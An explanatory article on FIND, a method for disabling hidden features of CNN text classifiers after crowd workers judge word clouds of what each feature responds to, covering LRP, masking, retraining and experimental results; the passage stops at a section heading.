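# Disabling learned hidden features of neural text classifiers after human inspection

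## What are the hidden features of a text classifier, and why switch some off?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and ordinary email, or positive and negative restaurant reviews. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from texts that people have labelled. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, called hidden features, and computes the label from those numbers alone. Some features respond to good evidence, such as words of praise in a positive review, but others respond to accidents of the training data, such as the name of someone who happened to write many of the texts in one class.

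Disabling hidden features after human inspection can repair a classifier that has picked up such accidents. Developers train the network as usual, show people what each feature responds to, and remove the effect of the features that people judge irrelevant. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) proposed this procedure for neural text classifiers in *FIND*, short for "Feature Investigation and Disabling".

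### The feature vector and the last layer

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues divide a classifier into two parts. A feature extractor turns the text into a vector f = [f₁, …, f_d], one number per feature. A last layer then turns f into a probability for each class:

p = softmax(Wf + b)

The matrix W has a row for each class and a column for each feature, and b holds one constant per class. Written out, the score of class k is

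s_k = W_k1·f₁ + W_k2·f₂ + … + W_kd·f_d + b_k

and softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The weight W_kj is therefore the amount by which the score of class k rises when feature j rises by one.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so with two classes, a feature's effect depends on the gap between its two weights. One feature in a sentiment classifier from the FIND experiments had a weight of 0.137 for "positive" and −0.135 for "negative", a gap of 0.272. When this feature has the value 3, it multiplies the odds of "positive" by e^0.816, or about 2.3. Another feature had weights of 0.209 for "positive" and 0.385 for "negative". It raises both scores, but it counts as evidence for a negative review because it raises the "negative" score more.

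Disabling a feature means removing its effect on every output score, usually by setting the feature's value or its column of W to zero.

Reading W this way assumes that the features feed directly into the class scores and are never negative. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) warn in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* that non-linear layers in between make it much harder to work out which class a feature supports. A negative feature value would turn support for a class into evidence against it. The convolutional networks in the FIND experiments meet both conditions.

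### How a convolutional classifier computes its features

A convolutional neural network (CNN) builds its features from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) described the simple one-layer design that FIND later used.

The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, in which words of similar use have similar lists. Then it slides filters along the text. A filter is a list of weights exactly as long as n word vectors laid end to end. At each position i the network multiplies the filter w with the vectors of the n words there, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. That last operation is the ReLU:

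c_i = ReLU(w · x_i + β), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here x_i is the n-gram that starts at word i, written as one long vector, and β is the filter's constant. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) illustrates how a filter slides over text with the sentence "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". A filter three words wide fits at seven positions in that sentence, so it produces seven numbers.

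Max-pooling keeps the largest of them and throws the rest away:

f_j = max(c₁, c₂, …)

Each filter thus contributes one number, whether the text has nine words or nine hundred. (Some versions apply the ReLU after the maximum instead of before it, which gives the same value.)

In a CNN text classifier, a feature is the highest score that one filter gives to any n-gram in the text. Jacovi and colleagues examined a filter from a classifier of electronics reviews. It gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, of which 1.58 came from "still", 1.22 from "working" and 3.62 from "perfect". It gave "works as good" 5.44. If a review contains both phrases and nothing that scores higher, the feature is 6.42, and "works as good" does not affect it. This makes CNNs unusually easy to inspect, because anyone with access to the network can trace each feature value to the single n-gram that produced it.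 An n-gram that does not score highest on any filter has no influence on the label.

The networks in the FIND experiments were small, with ten filters for each width of two, three and four words, giving 30 features. The filters had 27,030 learned numbers in total, but the last layer of a two-class version had only 62 (60 weights and two constants). Once people know what the 30 features respond to, they can read the rest of the classifier from a short table.

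Max-pooling always returns a value, even when a text contains nothing relevant to the filter. In a positive review of a product that "fits perfectly", the filters that support "negative" still pass on their best match, however poor. Jacovi and colleagues estimated a threshold for each filter, below which a value carries no useful information. On movie reviews, they could set the values below these thresholds to zero, about 44% of all pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. A picture of what a feature responds to should therefore give the most space to strong matches.

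A filter can also respond to more than one kind of phrase. In a classifier of Yelp reviews, the same researchers found a filter with two separate groups of strong matches. Phrases like "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful" made up 83% of the matches, and phrases like "go wrong when" made up the other 17%. Both groups signal praise, because Yelp reviewers mostly write that one *can't* go wrong, so the mix is harmless here. But a feature may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns. If one of these is real evidence and another is an accident of the data, disabling the feature removes both.

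A transformer classifier has the same kind of last layer but different layers before it. Instead of filters that each cover a few neighbouring words, it has attention layers that repeatedly mix information between all the words of a text. The base version of BERT, a widely used transformer from Google, ends in a vector of 768 features, each of which can depend on the whole text. These features aren't computed by taking a maximum over n-grams, so nobody can simply look up which words produced a value. The values can also be negative. Inspecting 768 features takes far longer than inspecting 30, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list among the limits of their method. They suggest disabling attention heads, the units that do the mixing, instead of individual features. Later researchers have tried sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few items from a large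 dictionary, hoping that the items are easier to interpret.

### Shortcuts, and scores that hide them

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for the label. The standard example comes from the task of telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, directly on words. It correctly labelled 94% of the held-out posts, which came from the same collection but were not used in training. When the researchers examined which words individual predictions relied on, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Removing the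 message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues removed headers and footers too, and their CNNs still learned to treat names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider as evidence for atheism.

The name "Keith" is a good predictor as long as Keith keeps posting to the same group. Held-out accuracy cannot reveal the problem, since Keith wrote some of the held-out posts too. Testing on out-of-distribution data, meaning texts from a different source than the training texts, can reveal it. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, and on these the classifier scored 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained a version on posts from which they had removed many of the suspect words by hand. It scored higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, but lower on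 the held-out newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant choosing the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

Accuracy has another weakness, which is that a large class can drown out a small one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 comments are harmless and 100 are abusive. A classifier that labels everything harmless is 90% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every class equally, whatever its size. For a single class, precision is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's texts that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

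F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is normally the plain average of F1 over the classes. In the example, F1 is about 0.95 for "harmless" and 0 for "abusive", so macro F1 is about 0.47.

The FIND results seem to use a slightly different formula for macro F1. For one classifier of Yelp reviews, the F1 scores of the two classes are 0.758 and 0.666, which average 0.712, but the reported macro F1 is 0.732. The gap could come from averaging precision and recall over the classes before taking their harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score than averaging the classes' F1 scores. This doesn't affect comparisons within the FIND experiments, but small differences between FIND's scores and those of other studies may mean little.

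### From correcting words to disabling features

People were correcting text classifiers well before anyone asked them about hidden features. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 studies from 2009 to 2021 in which people see an explanation of how a language-processing model works and give feedback, which is then used to change the model. Five of the studies, including the earliest, used Naive Bayes, a simple classifier with a separate weight for each word in each class, which makes words the natural thing to correct. In some of these systems, users changed the model by adjusting a bar chart of word weights.

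The practice continued with more complex models. Seven of the 15 studies used feedback on words or their weights and six used feedback on labels, with three using both. Thirteen showed people explanations of single predictions. Only FIND used feedback on learned features.

Feedback on words can work well. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers ten predictions of their flawed newsgroup classifier, each with the ten words that mattered most to that prediction. The words came from LIME, a method that deletes words from a text at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. Workers marked words that looked irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the workers had removed about 200 words on average, and accuracy had clearly improved on the web pages, which the workers didn't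 know existed.

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, had a less encouraging result. They gave 25 people with some training in machine learning a classifier of movie reviews and had them consider 56 words for removal, one at a time. Participants saw how removing each word would change F1 on 100 reviews. They removed 28 words on average, and F1 on the 100 reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews, for which participants saw no score, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763.

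Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite this study for the claim that fixes to individual predictions can add up to a worse classifier, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The drop on the 2,500 reviews could have been chance (p = 0.230), and the participants were removing words, not correcting predictions. Wu and colleagues did simulate users who repaired the worst-classified text and then moved on to the next, and found no reliable gain or loss on average. Editing in these simulations helped a little when the classifier had few texts to learn from and hurt when it had many. The newsgroup experiment probably turned out differently because its posts were full of obvious shortcuts, so almost any sensible deletion helped.

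The better argument for asking about features is that a CNN has no single weight for a word such as "Keith", whose vector passes through all 30 filters. Someone could delete "Keith" from the training texts, but would then have to find "Gregg" and "Schneider" too. If one feature responds to posters' names in general, a person can remove its influence with one decision. The 30 features also cover the whole classifier, while explanations of single predictions cover only the texts that someone opens. After their own attempt failed, Wu and colleagues had similarly proposed that tools show people a global picture of the model before inviting changes, but they did not test the idea.

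Features also have drawbacks. A feature is a blunter unit than a word, because disabling it removes everything its filter detects, including useful patterns. People still judge features one at a time, so a series of choices that each look reasonable could hurt the classifier, as it can with words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni add that explanations of a whole model can be too coarse to reveal rare faults, and that FIND worked better on blatant problems than on subtle ones. They also found that hardly any studies had compared different kinds of feedback under the same conditions. As of 2021, the preference for features over words was based on a plausible argument and the results of a single system.

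## How does FIND show a feature to a person and then disable it?

FIND needs only a trained classifier and its training texts. It identifies the words in those texts that produced each feature's value and draws them as a word cloud, in which larger type means stronger activation. People then choose the class that each cloud fits. If their choice differs from the class that the feature's weights support, the developers disable the feature. They then retrain the last layer on the same texts to make the best use of the remaining features.

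Unlike many other remedies, FIND doesn't require developers to know beforehand what is wrong with the classifier. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts, for example, helps only if someone already suspects gender bias. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that a single round of FIND could deal with gender, racial and religious bias together, though they tested only gender.

### Tracing a feature back to words

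Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes a number a neural network has computed and divides it among the inputs that produced it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, using heatmaps to show which pixels count for or against a label. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) first applied it to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*.

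LRP goes backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Take a neuron that multiplies its m inputs a₁, …, a_m by weights w₁, …, w_m, adds a constant β and applies the ReLU. LRP spreads the constant evenly, so the contribution of input i is

z_i = a_i·w_i + β/m

If the neuron has relevance R, input i receives the share

R_i = R · z_i / (ε + z), where z = z₁ + … + z_m

An input that supplied 60% of a neuron's sum gets about 60% of that neuron's relevance, and an input that lowered the sum gets a negative share. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the total of its shares from all of them.

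The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.999, so that z is only 0.001. Without ε, a neuron with relevance 1 would pass on shares of 5,000 and −4,999. An ε of 0.01 reduces these to about 455 and −454, but the shares no longer add up to R because ε absorbs some of the relevance. FIND uses an ε of 10⁻⁷, so almost no relevance is lost in ordinary cases.

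The formula in the FIND paper always adds ε to the denominator. Bach and colleagues instead subtract ε when z is negative, so the denominator always moves away from zero. The two versions agree for a CNN feature, because a feature that is positive after the ReLU must have a positive z.

FIND starts LRP from one hidden feature. It sets R to the feature's value f_j and leaves out the last layer, so each word's relevance is its contribution to that feature alone. Researchers who want to explain a prediction start LRP from the score of one class instead. That score depends on all 30 features, so the relevance of a word such as "Keith" combines its effects through every feature that responded to it. FIND repeats its calculation for every feature and every training text, which makes 25,890 calculations per classifier for the 863 newsgroup posts in the FIND experiments.

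Some evidence suggests that LRP picks out the right words. Arras and colleagues trained a CNN with 800 two-word filters to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They then deleted words from posts the network had labelled correctly, starting with those LRP rated most relevant. Accuracy fell faster than when they deleted words at random or in the order given by a method based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. When they deleted the words with the lowest relevance to the true topic from posts the network had labelled wrongly, accuracy rose. However, these tests used class scores, not the values of single features.

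### Why a CNN needs only the winning n-grams

The calculation is much simpler for a CNN with one layer of filters, because max-pooling keeps only one n-gram per filter. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) gives the steps for such a network. At the max-pooling step, a winner-take-all rule assigns all of the relevance to the n-gram with the highest score and zero to every other position.

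The relevance then passes through the filter to the words of the winning n-gram. Each number in a word's vector gets a share, and the relevance of the word is the sum of those shares. Since the ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, R is equal to z here, and the formula becomes

R_i = z · z_i / (ε + z) ≈ z_i

So the relevance of each word is simply what it contributed to the filter's score. For the phrase "still working perfect", LRP would return the same split between the three words that Jacovi and colleagues calculated, and nothing for the rest of the review. (This leaves aside the filter's constant, which LRP would split equally among the three words.)

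Extracting the consecutive words with non-zero relevance therefore gives the n-gram that max-pooling selected, and the relevance of those words adds up to the feature's value. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out this equivalence. A developer with a CNN could skip LRP, record the selected n-gram and its score for each training text, and get the same word cloud. The stabiliser ε is also hardly needed in this case, because R shrinks along with z, so the shares cannot become very large.

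Relevance describes how the feature got its value, not how the value would change without those words. In a review with both "still working perfect" (6.42) and "works as good" (5.44), LRP gives all the relevance to the first phrase. But deleting that phrase would make max-pooling select the second, and the feature's value would fall by only 0.98.

LRP is more useful for networks without max-pooling over n-grams. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word in both directions. Its features can be negative, so each one needed two word clouds, one with the three words of highest positive relevance from each training text and one with the three of most negative relevance. They suspected that these clouds did not describe the features accurately, and they used only CNNs when they went on to repair biased classifiers. They suggest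 that ReLUs inside the LSTM would keep its features from going negative, so one cloud per feature would be enough.

### What a word cloud shows and leaves out

Each training text adds at most one n-gram to a feature's word cloud, and the n-gram's score sets its font size. One cloud in the FIND paper, for a filter two words wide, contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Max-pooling also selects some n-grams that match the filter poorly. FIND doesn't apply a threshold to remove them, but most appear small because their scores are low.

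A phrase's size in the cloud depends on the score the filter gives it, not on how often it occurs. A phrase from a single training text can be the largest if its score is very high, while a shortcut with middling scores in hundreds of texts may be hard to see. The cloud is therefore a good guide to what activates the feature most, but it may be a poorer guide to what the feature usually contributes.

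The cloud also omits phrases that a filter suppresses. In a classifier of electronics reviews, Jacovi and colleagues found a filter that gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 but "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" in the middle position subtracted 3.4. A cloud would show the first phrase in large type and probably leave out the second, so a person couldn't tell from it that the filter responds to negation. Jacovi and colleagues recommend a fuller profile of each filter, with the class it supports, its threshold, the separate groups of phrases it detects, and near misses such as "is not useful".

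A fuller profile would be more accurate but harder to use. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a 2018 experiment in which showing people all of a model's internals made them worse at detecting its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in. FIND's pictures leave out detail so that people with no training in machine learning can judge them, which seems sensible when the judges are crowd workers.

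### Ten answers per cloud

Each small CNN in the FIND experiments has 30 features, and so 30 word clouds. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cut or padded every text to 150 words. They kept the pretrained word vectors fixed, so training changed only the filters and the last layer. For each task they trained three networks from different random starting points, repaired each one separately and averaged the results.

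Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each cloud. This gave 300 answers per network and 900 for the three networks of a task.

In the experiments on biased and shifted data, the workers chose which of the two classes the word cloud was relevant to (Atheism or Christian, for the newsgroup classifier), or answered "it could be either". In a two-class model, a feature supports the class with the larger weight in the feature's column of W. If the majority's choice was not that class, the developers disabled the feature.

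A feature can fail this test because the workers chose the opposite class or because they chose "it could be either". The cloud with "love my" could fail either way, depending on the task. If a sentiment classifier counted those phrases as evidence for a negative review, it would have linked them to the wrong class. If the task were sorting products into categories, the phrases would be useless, since people love all kinds of products.

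The question is only about the phrases in the picture, so workers don't have to know what a neural network is. It also doesn't mention the class that the weights support, so workers can't simply go along with the classifier. This is a strength of the design because developers can then learn something when the workers' answers match the weights.

Taking a majority vote among ten workers also limits the damage one careless worker can do. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend relying on collective feedback because individual feedback is often incomplete or wrong. They also list safeguards for crowdsourcing, such as a training phase and a few obvious questions to check whether people are paying attention. The votes can still split evenly, or four to three to three, and the FIND paper does not specify what happens then. Read literally, the rule would disable the feature unless a majority backs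 the class that its weights support.

The rule ignores the size of the weights, so it treats a feature with weights of 0.21 and 0.20 the same as one with weights of 1.2 and −1.2, although disabling the first would hardly change any prediction. It also cannot correct a feature. When workers judge a word cloud to be positive but the feature has a larger weight for the negative class, FIND disables the feature instead of reversing its weights.

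A separate study in the FIND paper, on restaurant reviews, used a finer scale to rank features. Workers chose among five answers, from "mostly conveys positive sentiment" to "mostly conveys negative sentiment", with a neutral answer in the middle. An answer scored 2 if it fully matched the class that the weights supported and −2 if it fully contradicted that class. The feature's score was the average over ten workers.

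A developer can also use FIND without crowd workers. The code that Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni released, which supports only CNNs, includes two interactive examples in which a developer inspects the word clouds and decides alone which features to disable. A specialised subject may require experts instead. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, writing about human debugging in general, note that a classifier of medical records would call for doctors.

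### The mask and the retrained last layer

To disable features, FIND adds a mask to the last layer. A mask is a matrix of ones and zeros that decides which features may reach the output. The layer becomes

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

The mask Q has the same shape as W, with a row for each class and a column for each feature. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of W by the entry of Q in the same position. At first every entry of Q is one, so the classifier behaves as before. To disable feature j, the developers set every entry in column j of Q to zero. This removes the term W_kj·f_j from the score of every class k, whatever the text contains.

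Zeroing a single entry of Q would disconnect a feature from only one class, but FIND does not do this.

FIND disables features with a mask, Q, instead of setting their weights in W to zero, because the developers then retrain the last layer on the original training data. Retraining would restore zeroed weights, since names such as "Keith" still predict the label in those data. With the mask, the output does not depend on the masked weights, and retraining does not change Q. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore class FIND among the methods that use feedback to influence training, unlike the approach of Ribeiro and colleagues, who deleted words from the training texts.

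During retraining, the developers freeze the feature extractor, so the filters keep their old values and only W and b can change. If people disable 12 of the 30 features in a two-class model, retraining adjusts only 38 numbers: two weights for each of the 18 remaining features, and two constants.

Retraining is useful because the old weights suited a classifier with all 30 features. A feature that detects words like "atheists" may have received a modest weight because the classifier could already rely on names for most predictions, and retraining can raise that weight. Freezing the filters keeps the workers' judgments valid. If the filters could change, a feature that people had approved for its atheist vocabulary might begin to detect names, and its word cloud would no longer describe it.

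The retrained layer still learns from the same flawed texts. If an approved feature responds partly to names, retraining may increase its weight for that reason.

The mask makes mistakes easy to undo. Before retraining, changing the zeros back to ones restores the original classifier exactly. After retraining, developers can change a column of the mask and rerun the last step without training any filters. But they cannot easily find out which decisions were mistakes, because FIND shows people word clouds and not how each choice affects accuracy.

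### A worked example

The following example, including all the votes, is invented. A classifier that separates posts about atheism from posts about Christianity has three features and no constants. The first feature responds to the names of frequent posters, the second to atheist words, and the third to church words.

| Feature | Weight for Atheism | Weight for Christianity | Majority of ten workers | Column of Q |
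|---|---|---|---|---|
| names | 1.2 | −1.2 | either (8 votes) | 0, 0 |
| atheist words | 0.8 | −0.8 | Atheism (9 votes) | 1, 1 |
| church words | −0.6 | 0.6 | Christianity (10 votes) | 1, 1 |

The weights of the "names" feature support Atheism, but most workers think a word cloud of names could belong to either class, so the developers disable that feature and keep the other two.

Now take a web page by a Christian author called Keith, which mentions a church service. Its feature vector is f = (1, 0, 1). Before the repair, the scores are

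Atheism: 1.2·1 + 0.8·0 − 0.6·1 = 0.6

Christianity: −1.2·1 − 0.8·0 + 0.6·1 = −0.6

Softmax gives P(Atheism) = e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.77, so the classifier mislabels the page as Atheism because of the author's name. Setting the first column of Q to zero removes the name's effect and changes the scores to −0.6 for Atheism and 0.6 for Christianity. P(Atheism) falls to about 0.23, so the label changes to Christianity.

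The same decision can make predictions worse on texts that resemble the training data. Suppose that another Keith, who does post to the atheism group, writes a short message about meeting for lunch. The message has the vector (1, 0, 0). The original classifier correctly predicts Atheism, with a probability of about 0.92. After the repair, the message has no active features, so both scores are zero and the probability is 0.5. Retraining the last layer could add constants that favour whichever class is more common among such texts, but it could not recover the information in the name.

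### Practical limits

A word cloud is made of fragments of the training texts, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues warn that it can reveal sensitive content to the people who inspect it. In their newsgroup experiment, the clouds displayed the names of real posters. This did little harm because the posts were already public, but revealing content from private emails or medical records would be more harmful. Asking ten strangers about each cloud makes the votes more reliable but also shows the material to more people. A company with confidential data might have to rely on a few of its own staff and accept less reliable judgments.

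The human work grows in proportion to the number of features. At ten answers per word cloud, BERT-base's 768 features would require 7,680 answers, even if one cloud per feature were enough.

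## Can people tell useful features from useless ones, and what does a wrong choice cost?

Disabling features helps only if people choose the right ones. Before repairing any classifiers, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether crowd workers can judge features from word clouds. Workers rated every feature of several small CNNs, and the researchers then disabled the features in groups, from the best rated to the worst. If the workers understood the word clouds, disabling the features they rated highest should reduce a classifier's performance most.

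### Sorting features into ranks

The researchers used very small training sets so that the networks would learn some useful features and some poor ones. One task was to label Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 500 training reviews. The other was to sort Amazon reviews into four product categories (clothing, digital music, office products, and toys and games), with 100 training reviews. The test sets contained 38,000 Yelp reviews and 20,000 Amazon reviews.

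Answers about Yelp features scored from −2 to 2, depending on how well they matched the weights. With Amazon's four product categories, the same scale would have needed nine answer options, so workers picked the category that fitted most of the phrases, or "none". The researchers rescaled each feature's four weights to run from 0 to 1, and gave the feature the rescaled weight of the category the worker picked. For a feature with weights of 0.5 for music, 0.1 for toys, −0.1 for office products and −0.3 for clothing, an answer of "music" would score 1, "toys" 0.5, "office products" 0.25, and "clothing" or "none" 0.

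The ten features with the highest average scores formed rank A, the next ten rank B and the last ten rank C. One rank C feature on Yelp had an average score of −0.7 because some workers thought its word cloud was positive, while the classifier used the feature as evidence for a negative review.

### What each rank was worth

The table shows the average macro F1 of three networks per task, with the standard deviation between them.

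| Ranks disabled | Ranks kept | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0.732 ± 0.04 | 0.829 ± 0.00 |
| A | B, C | 0.676 ± 0.04 | 0.744 ± 0.02 |
| B | A, C | 0.710 ± 0.06 | 0.785 ± 0.02 |
| C | A, B | 0.743 ± 0.04 | 0.821 ± 0.00 |
| A and B | C | 0.599 ± 0.04 | 0.556 ± 0.05 |
| A and C | B | 0.678 ± 0.03 | 0.669 ± 0.01 |
| B and C | A | 0.705 ± 0.06 | 0.754 ± 0.04 |

The workers' ratings tracked usefulness. On both tasks, disabling rank A features hurt performance most, followed by rank B and then rank C. The last three rows show the same order among classifiers with only ten features left. On Amazon, rank A alone scored 0.754, rank B alone 0.669 and rank C alone 0.556. The gap between ranks A and B on Yelp is small compared with the spread, so the Amazon results are stronger evidence.

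Disabling good features lowered macro F1 far more than disabling poor ones raised it. Without the rank A features, macro F1 fell by 0.056 on Yelp and 0.085 on Amazon, even with a retrained last layer. Disabling the rank C features raised the Yelp score by 0.011, well within the reported spread of 0.04. That spread describes how much the three networks differ from one another, not how much each one changed, so all three may have improved a little, but three networks are too few to be confident.

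FIND's formula for macro F1 may understate this gain. With rank C features disabled, F1 on positive Yelp reviews rose from 0.666 to 0.730 and F1 on negative ones hardly changed, so the plain average of the two scores rose by 0.030. However, the scores for positive reviews varied more between networks, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06.

On the Amazon dataset, even the worst-rated features (rank C) carried some signal. Disabling them lowered the score by 0.008, and a classifier using only those features scored 0.556, about twice what guessing would give if the four categories were equally common.

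Disabling features together can also reduce performance by more than the sum of their separate losses. On Amazon, disabling rank A reduced performance by 0.085 and disabling rank B by 0.044, but disabling both reduced it by 0.273, more than twice the sum. Disabling rank C reduced it by only 0.008 while the other features were active, but by 0.075 once rank A was disabled. This is probably because features overlap, so some can partly replace others until too few remain. Developers who plan to disable many features should therefore test the whole set together, because a feature that seems dispensable on its own may matter once others are disabled.

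The test reviews in this experiment came from the same sources as the training reviews, so a shortcut would count as a useful feature. Some of the signal in rank C may have come from shortcuts. The results show that people can recognise features that support the right label on familiar text, but not that disabling the features people reject makes a classifier work better on text from other sources.

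### A recurrent network where the ranks failed

The same experiment went less well with the bidirectional LSTM, which reads text word by word and needs two word clouds for each feature. It also had 30 features. Workers judged the cloud of words that raised a feature's value separately from the cloud of words that lowered it. The researchers scored the first answer by how well it matched the feature's weights and the second by how well it matched the opposite of those weights, then added the two scores.

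| Ranks disabled | Ranks kept | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0.799 ± 0.01 | 0.820 ± 0.01 |
| A | B, C | 0.798 ± 0.00 | 0.796 ± 0.01 |
| B | A, C | 0.785 ± 0.01 | 0.801 ± 0.01 |
| C | A, B | 0.793 ± 0.00 | 0.817 ± 0.02 |
| A and B | C | 0.763 ± 0.02 | 0.734 ± 0.02 |
| A and C | B | 0.787 ± 0.01 | 0.754 ± 0.04 |
| B and C | A | 0.769 ± 0.01 | 0.752 ± 0.03 |

On Yelp, disabling the ten best-rated features (rank A) made almost no difference, while disabling the middle ten (rank B) lowered the score by 0.014. The classifier also did better with only rank B features than with only rank A features. On Amazon, disabling one rank at a time lowered the score in the expected order, but the difference between ranks A and B was only 0.005.

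Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the word clouds did not describe the features accurately. They showed separate words instead of n-grams, so a feature that responds to "not good" might have appeared as "not" and "good". The other is that the features were redundant. On Yelp, disabling 20 of the 30 features never lowered macro F1 by as much as 5%.

If redundancy is the main reason, even perfect judges could not have predicted the losses well, because the remaining features would make up for any that were disabled. But redundancy does not easily explain why rank B alone beat rank A alone on Yelp, so the word clouds were probably part of the problem too. Redundancy also seems weaker on Amazon, where disabling 20 features lowered performance by up to 10%.

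### Misleading clouds

People can make a wrong choice for three reasons: the word cloud may misrepresent the feature, they may misread an accurate cloud, or they may read it correctly but find that the feature mixes good and bad patterns.

A word cloud can mislead even when its phrases share an obvious theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed sentences from four collections to a BERT model with no task-specific training. For each neuron they studied, they took the ten sentences from a single collection that activated it most. Two annotators both found a shared pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences.

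But a neuron's pattern depended on the text collection. One neuron responded most to questions about the meaning of songs on Quora, to dated historical events on Wikipedia, and to characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases in novels. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random combinations of neurons also produced clear patterns, in 82% of sets, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning.

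FIND's word clouds come only from the training texts, so a cloud may describe a feature well on newsgroup posts and badly on web pages. This problem should affect CNN filters less than BERT neurons, since each filter's score depends on only a few words, but new texts can still activate a filter with n-grams that never occurred in training.

A word cloud can also mislead by emphasising the strongest matches. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) examined a BERT classifier that sorts news by topic, using the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary (SAE features). The texts that activated one feature most strongly were all about nuclear weapons, but those that activated it more weakly were about international conflict in general. Another feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to *Star Trek* and to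 an unrelated use of "shuttled".

A description can therefore fit the strongest examples and still be wrong about much of what a feature does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. All 300 had scored highly on an automatic test that used strong activations and random text. Yet the neurons activated on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron described as detecting days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence.

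GPT-4 made these errors, but people who see only the strongest examples are prone to them too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises earlier crowdsourced studies for asking raters only whether a description fits the inputs with the highest activations. The answers don't show whether the description also fits inputs that activate the neuron weakly, or whether everything it describes activates the neuron. A sample of weaker matches beside each word cloud, or a second cloud from a different collection of texts, would help people notice both problems.

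### Misread clouds

People can also misjudge a feature when its word cloud is accurate. Qu, Arguello and Wang note in *A Case Study of Explaining Unintuitive Features in Sentiment Classification* that the word "problems" predicts a positive label in product reviews, presumably because satisfied customers often write that they had no problems. Someone who saw "problems" alone would probably link it to negative reviews, and FIND would then disable a useful feature. Clouds of n-grams reduce this risk because they can show "no problems" as a phrase.

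Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, observed people misreading feature descriptions. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features in the language model GPT-2, choosing only features with accurate descriptions. For each feature, participants wrote three phrases they expected to activate it and one near miss they expected not to. One feature responded to variants of "expected to", but its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant therefore wrote a near miss that only mentioned the phrase "expected to", and it activated the feature strongly.

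Shorter descriptions in a notation for word patterns worked as well or better for nine of the 12 features, but they could be too short. One feature's description was only "days of the week", so many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday". This activated the feature only slightly, because the feature responded best to days within full sentences. A word cloud could cause a similar misunderstanding, since it shows fragments without indicating which part matters.

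Some tasks are hard for people to judge even with a good picture of the features. Lay people are generally bad at detecting fake reviews and identifying a text's author, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider both tasks unsuitable for lay correction.

The votes alone don't show whether workers misread a feature or the classifier is at fault. When workers called that rank C cloud on Yelp positive, they may have been right, and the network may have learned the wrong association from its 500 reviews. Or the phrases may really have been more common in negative reviews. FIND disables the feature in either case. Developers could first check how often the phrases occur in each class, preferably in texts from another source.

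### Features that mix good and bad patterns

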